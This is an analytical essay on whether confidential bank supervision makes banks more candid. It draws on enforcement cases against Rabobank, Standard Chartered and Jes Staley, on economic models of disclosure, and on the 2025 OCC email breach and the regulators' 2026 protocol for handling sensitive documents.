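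An outside consultant had written reports describing the program's deficiencies. During an OCC examination of the program that began in November 2012, Rabobank made false and misleading statements about whether these reports existed. It also replied to the examiners' initial findings in February 2013 with false information about the state of the program. The bank demoted or dismissed two employees who had been questioning the program internally, partly to avoid "others contradicting our findings". These details come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million*.

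In February 2018 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and to obstruct an examination. The OCC (2018) separately found that it had concealed documents examiners had requested, in violation of 12 U.S.C. 481. The bank forfeited $368.7 million, including a $50 million penalty from the OCC, according to American Banker's *Rabobank's AML problems result in huge fines*. The Justice Department tied the total to the illicit money that had passed through the bank, so it is hard to say how much of it was for the concealment alone. A former vice president, George Martin, had already admitted helping the bank run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, in a deal that deferred his prosecution.

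The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how the OCC found out about the reports. According to the announcement, regulators had punished Rabobank in 2006 and 2008 for nearly identical failures, and its executives' motive was to avoid a third round of sanctions.

### Standard Chartered and the late phone call

In late 2017 the PRA worried that Standard Chartered might run short of dollars, and asked it to hold enough to last 91 days without access to most funding markets. The bank agreed to report its position daily. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2021) describes five errors that the bank found in those reports over the next year and a half, though nobody accused it of lying.

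| Error | Bank found it | Bank told the PRA | Effect on reported dollar position | Broke the 91-day floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 7, 2018 | Not at the time | $1.8 billion too low | No |
| 2 | May 15, 2018 | May 29, 2018 | $10 billion too high | No |
| 3 | Between May and July 2018 | July 30, 2018 | $3.3 billion too high | No |
| 4 | November 28, 2018 | April 1, 2019 | $7.9 billion too high | Yes |
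| 5 | May 28, 2019 | June 3, 2019 | About $2.5 billion too high | Contributed |

The bank discovered the fourth error when someone noticed a positive number in a spreadsheet cell that should have held zero or a negative number. The bank had counted collateral that belonged to clients without counting the need to return it. It immediately estimated the error's possible size at $10 billion and confirmed the error in mid-February, but did not tell the PRA until April 1, more than four months after the discovery. In the meantime, its staff attended meetings with the PRA held solely to discuss liquidity.

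The PRA fined the bank £46.55 million, reduced from £66.5 million because the bank settled early. The fine covered poor controls as well as the breach of Fundamental Rule 7. A later reconstruction showed that the bank had been below the 91-day floor on about 40 of 413 days, and that on four occasions it could have lasted fewer than 10 days.

According to the PRA, the bank's delay was due more to disorganization than deceit. The bank had no written policy on when to report such errors, and it was waiting to finish a wider review that included unrelated matters. Such a delay would be hard to punish under American law unless the bank had knowingly submitted false figures or a specific rule required it to correct them.

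The fine encourages a bank to report an error early, since lateness is itself punishable. But it also gives a bank that is already four months late, and thinks it can fix the problem quietly, more reason to say nothing. The early-settlement discount does little to change this, because it rewards cooperation only after an investigation has begun.

### Jes Staley's letter

In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the relationship between its chief executive, Jes Staley, and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays answered in a letter dated October 8, which Staley had approved. According to the FCA's final notice to Staley (FCA, 2025), the letter contained two misleading statements, one about how close the two men had been and the other about when they were last in contact.

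The letter denied that Staley and Jeffrey Epstein had a close relationship. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) recounts that Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in their emails. The two had also been in touch days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015, and indirectly in 2016 and 2017.

The FCA banned Staley from senior roles in finance, and the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, upheld the ban in June 2025. It found that Staley knew the letter was inaccurate and recklessly misled the FCA by letting it go out. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) lists three duties that Staley breached: to act with integrity, to be open with regulators and, as a senior manager, to disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect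 to hear. The tribunal reduced the fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had meanwhile decided to withhold deferred shares that Staley might otherwise have received.

The FCA had asked a direct question, so it could object to a misleading answer without relying on a duty to volunteer information. The duty also meant that Staley could not confine himself to the literal terms of the question. Mortgage Professional America's *Staley also fined £1.1 million over misleading statements* (2025) reports the tribunal's view that Staley had reason to play down the relationship and did not expect the full correspondence to come out.

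### What were they afraid of?

In all four cases the bank was dealing with its regulator under full confidentiality, and that was not enough to make it candid. Confidentiality helps only with fear of the public, so it matters whether the people involved feared the public or the regulator.

Rabobank's executives hid the consultant's reports from the OCC because the OCC could punish them, and a stronger promise of confidentiality would not have changed that. Drew's complaint about the 2010 examination was that the OCC was interfering with investment decisions, which suggests that stronger confidentiality would not have helped there either. It isn't clear that fear was a motive at Standard Chartered.

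The best evidence for the usual argument for secrecy, that banks tell examiners less when they fear exposure, also comes from JPMorgan. In early 2012 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, ordered the bank to stop sending the OCC daily profit figures for its investment bank. The bank told examiners that it was limiting what it shared because somebody had been leaking its data, although the OCC had not caused the leaks. If that was the real reason, fear of exposure did reduce what the bank told its examiners. But Dimon also said that the OCC didn't need the figures, and the interruption lasted less than a week. The whale trades were in a different part of the bank, so the missing reports would not have revealed them.

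Staley probably had both the public and the FCA in mind. The facts would have been embarrassing in the newspapers, and the FCA had the power to decide whether he was fit to run a bank.

Confidentiality helped JPMorgan mislead investors, who had no practical way to check what the bank said about its disclosures to regulators. On April 13, 2012, its chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told investors that the derivatives positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". The bank had first described those positions to the OCC only a few days earlier, in general terms.

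The power to compel answers did not work much better. It worked when examiners knew exactly what to ask for, as with the missing valuation reports, but it failed when the bank was willing to lie about whether a document existed, and it was little use when the bank answered vaguely. After April 6 the OCC repeatedly asked JPMorgan which of its assets the derivatives were supposed to protect. It never got the data, and it imposed no immediate penalty for the delays. A legal power that examiners hesitate to use probably has less effect on a bank than the statute suggests.

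Outside evidence helped reveal some of these problems. Newspapers exposed the whale trades before the bank or the OCC did, and emails contradicted the Barclays letter. Standard Chartered's error is the only one the regulator clearly learned about from the bank, which took four months to report it.

### The concealments that got caught

A defender of the present system could fairly reply that these four examples were picked because they were scandals. Banks talk to their examiners every day, and most of what they say never becomes a case. Secrecy may produce a great deal of ordinary candor that the public never hears about.

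An invented example shows how strong this reply is. Suppose that banks come across 1,000 serious pieces of bad news a year. They hide 100 of them under strict confidentiality and 400 without it, and volunteer the rest. If 1 in 25 concealments eventually becomes public, there are 4 scandals a year with confidentiality and 16 without. Someone who studies the 4 scandals under the first system will correctly find that they all happened despite confidentiality, but will not see the 12 that confidentiality prevented.

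The reply does not show that the numbers look like this, though. Even if confidentiality made no difference, there would still be a handful of scandals, and all of them would have happened under it. The cases show that confidentiality is not enough to make banks candid, but they do not show whether it helps.

The missing evidence could also point either way. Confidentiality hides the cases in which a bank voluntarily confessed a problem to its examiner, since the confession is itself CSI, but nobody knows about the successful concealments either. This weakens the OCC's argument in the Bank of America suit, where it cited the daily experience of its 2,500 examiners. Examiners know much more about what banks have told them than about what banks have kept back. The examination team at JPMorgan, for example, thought the investment office was low-risk until they learned otherwise from the newspapers.

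JPMorgan kept disclosing broken risk limits in its routine reports while its executives played down the portfolio. This suggests that banks are more likely to disclose bad news in a standard report than in a conversation where somebody has to decide to mention it. However, other standard reports stopped arriving.

Standard Chartered volunteered its $10 billion error, which broke no limit, within two weeks, but took more than four months to report a smaller one that did. This is consistent with a bank that is open when openness carries little risk. However, the fifth error also contributed to a breach, and the bank reported it in six days. By then the PRA already knew about the fourth, so the bank had less to lose by reporting another, or its staff may have learned to report sooner. Five errors at one bank are too few to show which explanation is right. A proper test would compare what similar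 banks volunteer under stronger and weaker secrecy, including banks that never get into trouble.

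## Does secrecy make banks more candid?

In theory, secrecy makes banks more candid, as long as they also expect to be penalized for hiding things. Nobody has measured the effect directly. Economists have worked out when a bank would rather confess than conceal, and have studied what happened when regulators started to publish some of their decisions. But those studies mostly measure how regulators and investors behaved, not how much banks told their examiners.

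### Prescott's model

Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, set out the main economic argument for secrecy in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). He argues that information about banks becomes more expensive for supervisors to collect if they publish it. He is responding to the case for disclosure, which is that supervisors already spend a great deal on learning about banks, investors want the same information, and it is wasteful for investors to collect it again.

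*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains why secrecy makes banks more candid. A bank that reports bad news always has to deal with the supervisor's response, and if the supervisor publishes the news, with the market's as well. Neither response matters much to a healthy bank, but a troubled bank has the most to lose from publication, and the supervisor needs its information most. Publication therefore leaves the supervisor with worse information or makes it spend more to find out what it needs.

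Prescott's model also explains why regulators forbid a bank to publish its own rating, even a good one. If they lifted the ban, banks with a composite rating of 1 would announce it at once. Investors would conclude that every silent bank had a 2 or worse, so banks with a 2 would announce theirs to avoid being mistaken for a 3. This would continue until only the weakest banks were silent, and investors could infer their ratings too. Allowing banks to publish therefore has the same effect as requiring it, provided that banks can't fake a rating and that investors treat silence as bad news.

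The financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt reply to Prescott in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024). They point out that his model needs penalties even under full secrecy, because a bank has reasons to mislead even a supervisor who publishes nothing. They also object that Prescott leaves out any benefit from letting investors put pressure on badly run banks. If there is one, they argue, the solution is to publish and raise the penalties for untruthful or incomplete answers. Whether that is practical depends on how high the penalties would have to be.

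### When does confessing pay?

In an invented example, a bank discovers a flaw in its controls that would cost $10 million to fix. If outsiders learn of the flaw, the bank loses $200 million from reduced business and higher borrowing costs. If the bank tells its examiner, the news reaches outsiders with probability *s*. If it says nothing, the examiner finds the flaw anyway with probability 0.2, in which case the bank pays for the fix plus a $140 million penalty.

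In millions of dollars, disclosing costs the bank an average of 10 + 200*s*, where *s* is the chance of a leak. Hiding costs an average of 0.2 × (10 + 140) = 30. Disclosing is cheaper only if *s* is below 10%, so a bank that puts the chance of a leak at one in seven will not disclose.

Without the penalty, hiding the flaw costs 0.2 × 10, or 2, while disclosing it costs at least 10, so the bank hides it even if secrecy is perfect. With these numbers, perfect secrecy doesn't change the bank's choice unless the penalty exceeds 40.

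A reward can partly replace the penalty. Suppose the overseer publishes a review of the firm, and a good review is worth 15. Disclosing then costs 200*s* − 5, which is less than the cost of hiding if *s* is below 3.5%. This works only if the firm expects a good review despite the flaw, and only if hiding the flaw rules out that review. If the firm still gets the good review whenever the overseer misses a hidden flaw, hiding earns the firm 10 on average, while disclosing earns it at most 5.

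The regulator can also use publicity instead of the penalty, by publishing only the flaws that banks tried to hide. Hiding a flaw then costs a bank 0.2 × (10 + 200), or 42, on average, so the bank does better to disclose it as long as *s* is below 16%.

| | Average cost of hiding | Average cost of disclosing | Disclosing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 140 | 30 | 10 + 200*s* | *s* is below 10% |
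| No penalty | 2 | 10 + 200*s* | Never |
| No penalty; good review worth 15, only for firms that disclose | 2 | 200*s* − 5 | *s* is below 3.5% |
| No penalty; regulator publishes the hidden flaws it finds | 42 | 10 + 200*s* | *s* is below 16% |

Mehran and Spatt's proposal corresponds to setting *s* at 100%. Disclosing then costs 210, and hiding costs 0.2 × (10 + 200) plus a fifth of the penalty. For disclosure to cost less, the penalty would have to exceed 840, six times the original. Alternatively, regulators could leave the penalty at 140 and find more than 60% of hidden flaws instead of 20%. Both are possible, but American regulators don't seem close to either. When the OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million over the London Whale trades, it did not list the withholding of information among its grounds.

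The example so far leaves out the examiner's response to a flaw the bank volunteers, which may be a matter requiring attention or a worse rating. If the bank would lose more than 20 as a result, it keeps quiet even with perfect secrecy and a penalty of 140. The example also assumes that the bank knows these numbers and acts on them, which poorly describes a disorganized bank such as Standard Chartered.

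### Paying for candor

The same calculation applies to anyone deciding whether to confess to an authority. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, with environmental and safety rules in mind. They found that self-reporting saves the authority the money it would spend catching people who come forward, and that it benefits people who dislike risk by replacing an uncertain sanction with a definite one.

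For this to work, a bank must expect to lose no more by coming forward than by staying silent. In the example, the expected loss from staying silent is 30. Fixing the problem accounts for 10, so the examiner's reaction and the risk of publicity can add no more than 20. Secrecy reduces the expected loss from publicity, but a regulator could also be more lenient with banks that confess, or catch more of those that don't.

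Leniency also has a drawback, which Berlin (2015) analyzes in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*. In Prescott's model, outsiders never see how the supervisor responds when a bank confesses. Berlin instead assumes that the regulator can keep the examination secret but not the remedy, because investors notice when a bank raises capital or cuts its dividend.

Each bank in Berlin's model is either strong or weak, and knows which. The regulator wants weak banks to raise capital, which they would rather not do. It checks every bank that claims to be strong and detects a lie with probability *m*. Its worst punishment is to make the liar raise the capital it should have raised anyway. Let *H* be the chance that a bank claiming to be strong escapes raising capital, if the check turns up nothing, and let *L* be the chance that a bank admitting weakness escapes. A weak bank tells the truth only if

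*L* ≥ (1 − *m*) × *H*

In other words, a weak bank must be at least as likely to escape a demand for capital by confessing as by lying. If the regulator never asks apparently strong banks for capital, *H* is 1. A regulator that detects 20% of lies must then excuse at least 80% of the weak banks that confess, while one that detects 90% must excuse at least 10%.

Economists call this leniency forbearance. It leaves some weak banks with too little capital, and investors who know about the policy charge banks more for uninsured debt. Berlin therefore agreed with regulators that publishing makes banks less truthful, but found that publishing can still be the better policy. This is most likely when the regulator's own assessments are inaccurate, because getting banks to be candid then requires the most forbearance.

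Berlin's result depends on penalties being limited. If regulators could impose very large ones, they could get the truth under secrecy with almost no downside, and secrecy would always be better. Mehran and Spatt use large penalties to argue for publication, because they count the benefits of investors' scrutiny. Heavy penalties for lying are useful under either policy, so they don't determine which is better.

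A newer model separates the risk of leaks from the other reasons a bank might not report honestly. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) considers banks that pool their estimates of which transactions involve money laundering. An honest estimate gives away information and creates compliance work for the bank. Banks report truthfully if the reward for accuracy outweighs these two drawbacks combined. This is easier to achieve when a bank's reports barely affect its workload, for example because audits, subpoenas and defaults trigger investigations whatever the bank reports. Confidentiality reduces only the drawback of giving away information, so it won't change the behavior of a bank that keeps quiet to avoid extra work.

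### Why stress tests are different

In a stress test, regulators estimate whether a bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. American regulators published the results for the 19 largest banks in 2009, during a financial crisis. Prescott and Slivinski supported publishing these results, although they opposed publishing the results of routine examinations. The stress test was meant to reassure investors and creditors, so its results had to be public.

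Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, reviewed the theory. They counted two benefits of publishing: investors can discipline banks, and the public can discipline supervisors. They also described four problems:

- Publication can disrupt lending and risk sharing between banks.
- Banks may make worse decisions in order to look good on the test.
- Investors may overreact to a result that everyone sees at once.
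- Traders have less reason to do their own research, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

On balance, they favored publishing stress test results because it makes the financial system more stable, even though it may make individual banks less efficient.

The four problems do not include a loss of candor. That makes sense for stress tests, which run largely on data that every bank must submit in a standard form. For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't carry over to ordinary examinations, where the head of lending can choose whether to mention a bad portfolio.

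According to Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests*, Goldstein and Sapra recommend that the Federal Reserve keep its stress-test models secret so that banks can't prepare for the test instead of managing their risks. They also recommend publishing each bank's exposures by asset type, country and maturity so that investors can judge whether a bank cheated.

### Enforcement orders after 1989

The best natural experiment in publicizing bank supervision began in August 1989, when Congress made American regulators publish every final enforcement order against banks. Until then, regulators had kept even these formal orders confidential. Congress changed the rule after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations.

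Banks had opposed the idea. When the FDIC proposed in 1985 to publish its orders voluntarily, only 57 of 768 comment letters were in favor, according to *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019). Many opponents predicted bank runs. *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* (Willardson and Brunmeier, 2006) describes another prediction, that examiners would become less forthcoming about their conclusions.

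Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy compared how regulators behaved before and after the change. Their freedom-of-information requests for the old orders failed, so they used the notices that regulators published when an order ended, which gave the bank's name and the date the order began. Many orders from the late 1980s were still in force when the law took effect in August 1989, but this method misses any that ended before then. The researchers therefore looked back only four years, since regulators and banks usually take two to four years to resolve an order. They later added a batch of orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives.

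The published version, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, finds that regulators issued more orders after 1989, intervened sooner and relied more on signs of trouble that the public could see. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives the main numbers:

| What they measured | Change after 1989 |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of an order at a bank with many bad loans (75th percentile), relative to one with few (25th) | Rose from 1.48 times to 1.75 times |
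| Enforcement where newspaper circulation was high | 40% more likely and 31% faster |
| Text of the orders | 46% more words, more boilerplate, and 5.5 more years of education needed to understand them |
| Failure of banks that received an order | 36–45% more likely, and almost nine months sooner |

In the 2019 draft, the figure in the first comparison rose from 1.27 to 1.81. The size of the change therefore depends on the sample and the method, but the direction is the same in both versions.

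The newspaper result matters because the 1989 law also gave regulators new powers, including much larger fines. Although those powers could explain why regulators became more active in general, they can't easily explain why regulators changed more in places with more newspapers.

The study is a weak test of banks' candor, though, because Congress made only the final orders public. What a bank told its examiners stayed confidential throughout. Regulators' greater reliance on public signs could mean that banks were telling them less in private, but it could equally mean that regulators wanted to defend their orders with figures anyone could check. The boilerplate is better evidence, but it is evidence about examiners, not banks. Regulators seem to have written less frankly once they knew the public would read the result, which supports the part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about examiners'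 frankness.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) do support one premise of the argument for secrecy, that publicity hurts weak banks. They found that uninsured deposits, which depositors can lose if a bank fails, fell at banks with public orders, especially when the press covered the orders. In the 2019 draft, total deposits at these banks fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to banks whose orders had been secret. The banks also failed sooner, even though their capital ratios and asset quality improved. Prescott and Slivinski note that early action can reduce the deposit insurer's losses, so faster failure isn't always bad, but a banker who expects it has a good reason to keep quiet.

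Mehran and Spatt think the fear of runs is probably unfounded. They point out that no run followed a 2024 leak, which revealed that the OCC had rated 11 of 22 large banks only "fair" on operational risk and governance. But depositors couldn't tell from that count which banks to leave, so the fall in deposits at named banks is better evidence.

Willardson and Brunmeier, who both worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, examined whether the predictions made in 1989 had come true. Orders against institutions peaked at 592 in 1992 and fell to 81 in 1996, roughly in line with the number of weak banks. They also found that banks preferred signing a "written agreement" to receiving a "cease and desist" order, because the public would read the title. But they could not check whether examiners had become less forthcoming, because the findings behind each order are still confidential.

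### Capital requirements in the euro area

European researchers can study a more recent change. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets each large bank a "Pillar 2 requirement", extra capital to cover risks that the general rules miss. In January 2020 it published these requirements bank by bank for the first time.

Oxford Law Blogs' *The Bright Side of Transparency* (2021) summarizes a study by Nordine Abidi and three other economists, who compared the ECB's view of each bank with private credit agencies' ratings. When the ECB's view was more favorable and its requirement for the bank had not been public before, the bank's bonds rose in price and more investors, especially foreign ones, bought them. Investors evidently learned something new from the ECB.

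Beyer and Dautović, in *Bank transparency and market efficiency*, compared banks whose requirements were public with banks whose requirements were not. They estimate that publication lowered a bank's funding costs by 11.5% on average, and by 31.1% for the safest quarter of banks. Their data run from 2014 to the first quarter of 2020, almost entirely before the ECB's publication. At that time 69% of the 120 large banks had published their own requirement, some because European market-abuse law obliged them to and others by choice. Healthier banks may have been more willing to publish, which would exaggerate the estimated benefit. Beyer and Dautović ran several checks for this, but it is hard to rule out completely.

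Both studies measure what investors paid, and neither would show a change if banks had started telling the ECB less. The second bears on Prescott's claim that voluntary publication turns into compulsory publication. If investors treated silence as bad news, weak banks that stayed silent should have paid more for funding. Beyer and Dautović found that among the silent banks, the riskier ones paid less. Nearly a third of the banks also stayed silent, though differences in national secrecy rules may explain some of this. Perhaps American regulators could let banks publish their ratings without forcing every bank to do so. But a capital requirement is harder to interpret than a grade from 1 to 5, and investors might be quicker to notice a missing grade.

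### The "curse" of secrecy

Peter Conti-Brown, a legal scholar who studies the history of bank supervision, objects to secrecy for a different reason. In Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, he argues that the law should balance frank exchange against public accountability, and that accountability is "almost completely missing". Regulators decide how much the public learns about their own work. Consumers don't find out when examiners catch a bank mistreating its customers, and investors don't find out about adverse findings that securities law would make most other companies disclose. When Conti-Brown and the historian Sean Vanatta asked for records, agency lawyers refused to release some that were more than a century old. Other records have been destroyed.

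The argument that secrecy makes banks more candid is weakest for records about a century old. Letting historians read about a loan made in 1910 gives a bank today little reason to be less frank with examiners.

Secrecy prevents investors from seeing supervisors' findings about a bank's current problems. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024) reports that in June 2023 the Federal Reserve had 221 open supervisory findings at 18 large banks, up from 157 a year earlier. About half of the 18 lacked a satisfactory rating, but investors could not find out which ones.

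Mehran and Spatt explain why supervisors might do worse work when the public can't see it. Supervisors told them that examiners often delay a downgrade for several quarters for fear of being wrong, even when a bank is plainly in poor condition. At large banks, supervisors may repeatedly warn of a downgrade instead of making it. Mehran and Spatt also cite Lambert's finding that regulators were nearly 44% less likely to start enforcement against banks that lobby. Their main example is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 and by one estimate had been effectively insolvent since the previous September. They admit that publishing its ratings probably wouldn't have helped, because the ratings were too generous.

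Kleymenova and Tomy's results favor the critics on this point, since regulators acted sooner and more often once the public could see their orders.

The critics disagree about what to publish. Conti-Brown's most drastic option is to abolish CSI as a category, and his mildest is to release everything after some years, as the Federal Reserve does with its deliberations on monetary policy. Federal Financial Analytics' *Make Camels Ratings Public Already* proposes publishing each bank's overall rating and keeping the examination reports secret. That would protect the details of what a bank said, but a bad rating would probably frighten depositors most, so Prescott's objection applies almost in full. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, wanted large banks to disclose significant findings themselves, with their own explanations, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

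William Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed publication after six months. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) argues that a delay doesn't protect a bank that has disclosed a problem but still hasn't fixed it. It also cites the risk that insiders would trade on the news before it came out. If the regulator in the invented example kept the penalty of 140 and published every flaw after a delay, including the hidden ones it found, a bank would gain from disclosing only if the delay cut the damage from 200 to less than 25. Six months might be enough to do that for a faulty spreadsheet, but not for a portfolio of bad property loans.

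Defenders of secrecy mostly repeat the argument that it makes banks more candid. Andrew Hove, an earlier vice chairman of the FDIC, told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know their supervisors will keep information in "the strictest confidence" (quoted by Berlin). Regulators sometimes use the argument where it hardly applies. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reproduces a letter from New York's financial regulator, which had investigated how Goldman Sachs decided who could have an Apple credit card. The regulator refused to release the data on applicants, partly on the grounds that confidentiality encourages open communication with the firms it supervises. The applicants' privacy was a better reason, because a regulator investigating a lender can demand such data and doesn't need the lender to volunteer them.

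Prescott and Slivinski offer a more useful reply, which is to audit the supervisor after a bank fails. Inspectors general already do this, and their reports can be blunt. The Federal Financial Analytics column describes reports on banks that failed after the 2008 crisis, which list many obvious warnings that examiners missed or ignored. But such audits come too late for the bank's customers, and a supervisor who ignores a weak bank is never audited if the bank survives. Congress could extend the audits to a random sample of open banks and have the auditors publish their conclusions about the supervisors without naming the banks. The auditors could also count how often those banks had volunteered bad news, which researchers outside the agencies cannot do.

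## What happens when supervisors leak, share or publish what banks tell them?

After a leak, banks change how they send information to their supervisors, and some send less for a while. It is harder to tell whether they also volunteer less bad news, because outsiders can notice a pause in file transfers but not a remark that a banker withholds. In the past dozen years, hackers have stolen supervisory information, an employee of a supervisor has passed it to a friend, and supervisors have published it on purpose. Two American agencies now want to let banks share more of it themselves.

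### The hackers in the OCC's email

In May 2023 an intruder got into the OCC's email system, and the agency didn't notice for about 21 months. The intruder used a service account, which is normally used by software rather than a person, with administrator privileges. Bloomberg reported that the intruder accessed more than 100 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails, according to Banking Dive. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers.

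Microsoft warned the OCC about the unusual activity on February 11, 2025, and the OCC disabled the account the next day. On February 26 the OCC (2025) announced that it had resolved an incident affecting a limited number of accounts, with "no indication of any impact to the financial sector at this time". Six weeks later the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that some banks learned how serious the breach was only from the press.

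Banks regularly send the OCC financial data and reports on their cybersecurity defenses and weak points. Some submissions include the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases. In mid-April the OCC could not yet tell banks whether the hackers had taken any of this.

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Bank of America reportedly stopped sending the OCC information electronically. David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the OCC, sympathized with the banks' security worries but told Bloomberg that the pause signaled a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's power to examine. That seems too strong, because the OCC's on-site examiners could still access the banks' records.

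Citigroup did not limit what it shared. Robertson and colleagues point out that an OCC order had put it under tighter oversight than its peers, which suggests that a bank with more to fear from its regulator is slower to withhold information. But a source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had never sent classified information by email, so it may have had less reason to change.

The episode is good evidence that the risk of a leak affects what banks do. In the invented example of a bank weighing a confession against the chance of a leak, the model predicts this behavior when that chance rises. The episode is weaker evidence about candor, because most of the files the banks withheld were ones examiners had asked for, and the examiners could still read them on the premises. Nobody has published a count of how often bankers volunteered bad news before and after February 2025.

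The usual argument for secrecy is about how depositors and investors would react, but the banks also feared the hackers. A hacker with a list of a bank's security holes can attack the bank directly, even if its finances are excellent. A leaked network diagram may therefore do great harm to a healthy bank that would lose little if its rating leaked.

### How the OCC responded

The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in an April 14 letter that it had reset every credential in its Microsoft system and hired two security firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, to investigate. Mandiant was also checking BankNet and the Large File Transfer system, which banks use to send documents to examiners. The OCC promised to tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information about it. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, had already acknowledged that "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" contributed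 to the breach.

Four financial trade groups complained to the Treasury that June. Their letter, SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), describes banks disconnecting from the OCC, following their ordinary procedures for a hacked supplier, while some examiners still expected them to submit sensitive data through the usual channels. The groups wanted regulators to suspend requests for information during a breach, and argued that forcing a bank to reconnect too early could make the bank break its own security rules.

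The groups made four requests:

1. hold the agencies to the security standards that banks must meet
2. let banks keep sensitive data on their own systems
3. tell banks promptly when a regulator loses their data
4. combine overlapping examinations

The fourth request is relevant to security because the fewer files a bank sends, the fewer a hacker can find. Bank staff reported an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, and a quarter of the requests made during the examination duplicated another agency's. These figures come from the industry, which has other reasons to want fewer examinations.

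The OCC has since tightened its defenses. According to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), three outside security firms now help it assess its systems, including BankNet. But in February 2026 a researcher acting in good faith found another vulnerability, this time in BankNet. The OCC says it fixed the flaw the day after the researcher reported it. It also suspended some systems, which are now back online.

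### Reading the file at the bank

On July 16, 2026, the three main bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) issued a joint protocol for the most sensitive documents. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives four examples: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (in which a bank pays people to try to break into its systems), technical details of weaknesses in a bank's computer controls, and plans for replacing senior executives.

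Under the procedure, the bank first tells its examiners which requested documents it considers highly sensitive. After discussing it with the bank, the examiners decide whether they agree and how to review the material. They can read it on site, view it on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. If they later decide they need the document itself for the supervisory record, they can take it with their superiors' approval. A bank that disagrees can take its objection higher up in the agency.

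Suppose the imaginary bank with the stale appraisals has a penetration test showing that a default password opens its wire-transfer system. Before, it might have uploaded the report to BankNet. Now an examiner can read it on one of the bank's own laptops. The examiner still learns about the password, but someone who later breaks into the OCC does not. This is an improvement on both full transfer and no transfer, since it reduces the risk of a leak without the bank having to say less. (AI developers could use the same method with outside evaluators.)

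The regulators insist that they have given up no access. The FDIC's (2026) press release said the agencies would have the information "at all times during an examination". The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, welcomed the statement as "making clear" that banks can keep control of highly sensitive data on their own systems. That goes somewhat further than the text, which only promises to consider such options. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association also welcomed the statement, praising the greater flexibility and the promise to notify banks of breaches.

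### What a bank might still keep back

A second industry document from the same month asks for much more than the agencies offered. SIFMA, which represents securities firms and banks, reports in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that some institutions already give examiners certain information only in conversation, or decline to hand over certain files. It recommends that banks not share succession plans, or penetration test results that a hacker could use to do serious damage, because it believes the harm from a leak outweighs any examiner's need to see them.

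There is a good argument for this with succession plans, which can move a share price and tell an examiner little about bad loans. It is much harder to defend for penetration tests. A test that finds a serious security flaw is clearly bad news for the bank, and an examiner who cannot see the results has to trust the bank's description of them. The joint statement does not give banks the right to refuse.

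SIFMA also favors oral briefings, summaries and samples, which reduce the number of copies but give the bank more control over what the examiner learns. In the whale trades, JPMorgan's routine written reports revealed more than its executives told examiners in conversation. If the imaginary bank picks the sample of loan files, it has already chosen what to leave out, so the head of lending no longer needs to keep quiet about the unsampled portfolio.

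Reading documents on the bank's computers has subtler drawbacks. SIFMA wants the bank's software to record what examiners view, which is sensible security but also lets the bank see which documents interest them. If an examiner opens the same valuation report three times, the bank has some warning of the next question. Examiners who don't take copies may also find it harder to show, a year later, what the bank did or didn't tell them. They can avoid this by copying the important documents, but those copies would be stored in the kind of system that hackers broke into.

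### The 72-hour promise

The agencies also promised to notify a bank within 72 hours when a material breach exposes its confidential supervisory information. The bank can then change a password or fix a security flaw before anyone exploits it.

The commitment is weaker than the press release suggests. In the press release, the 72 hours run from "discovery", but in the statement itself they start only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In 2025 the OCC confirmed the intrusion on February 12 and was still working out in mid-April whose information the hackers had read. Under the statement's wording, the 72 hours might not have started for some banks even after two months.

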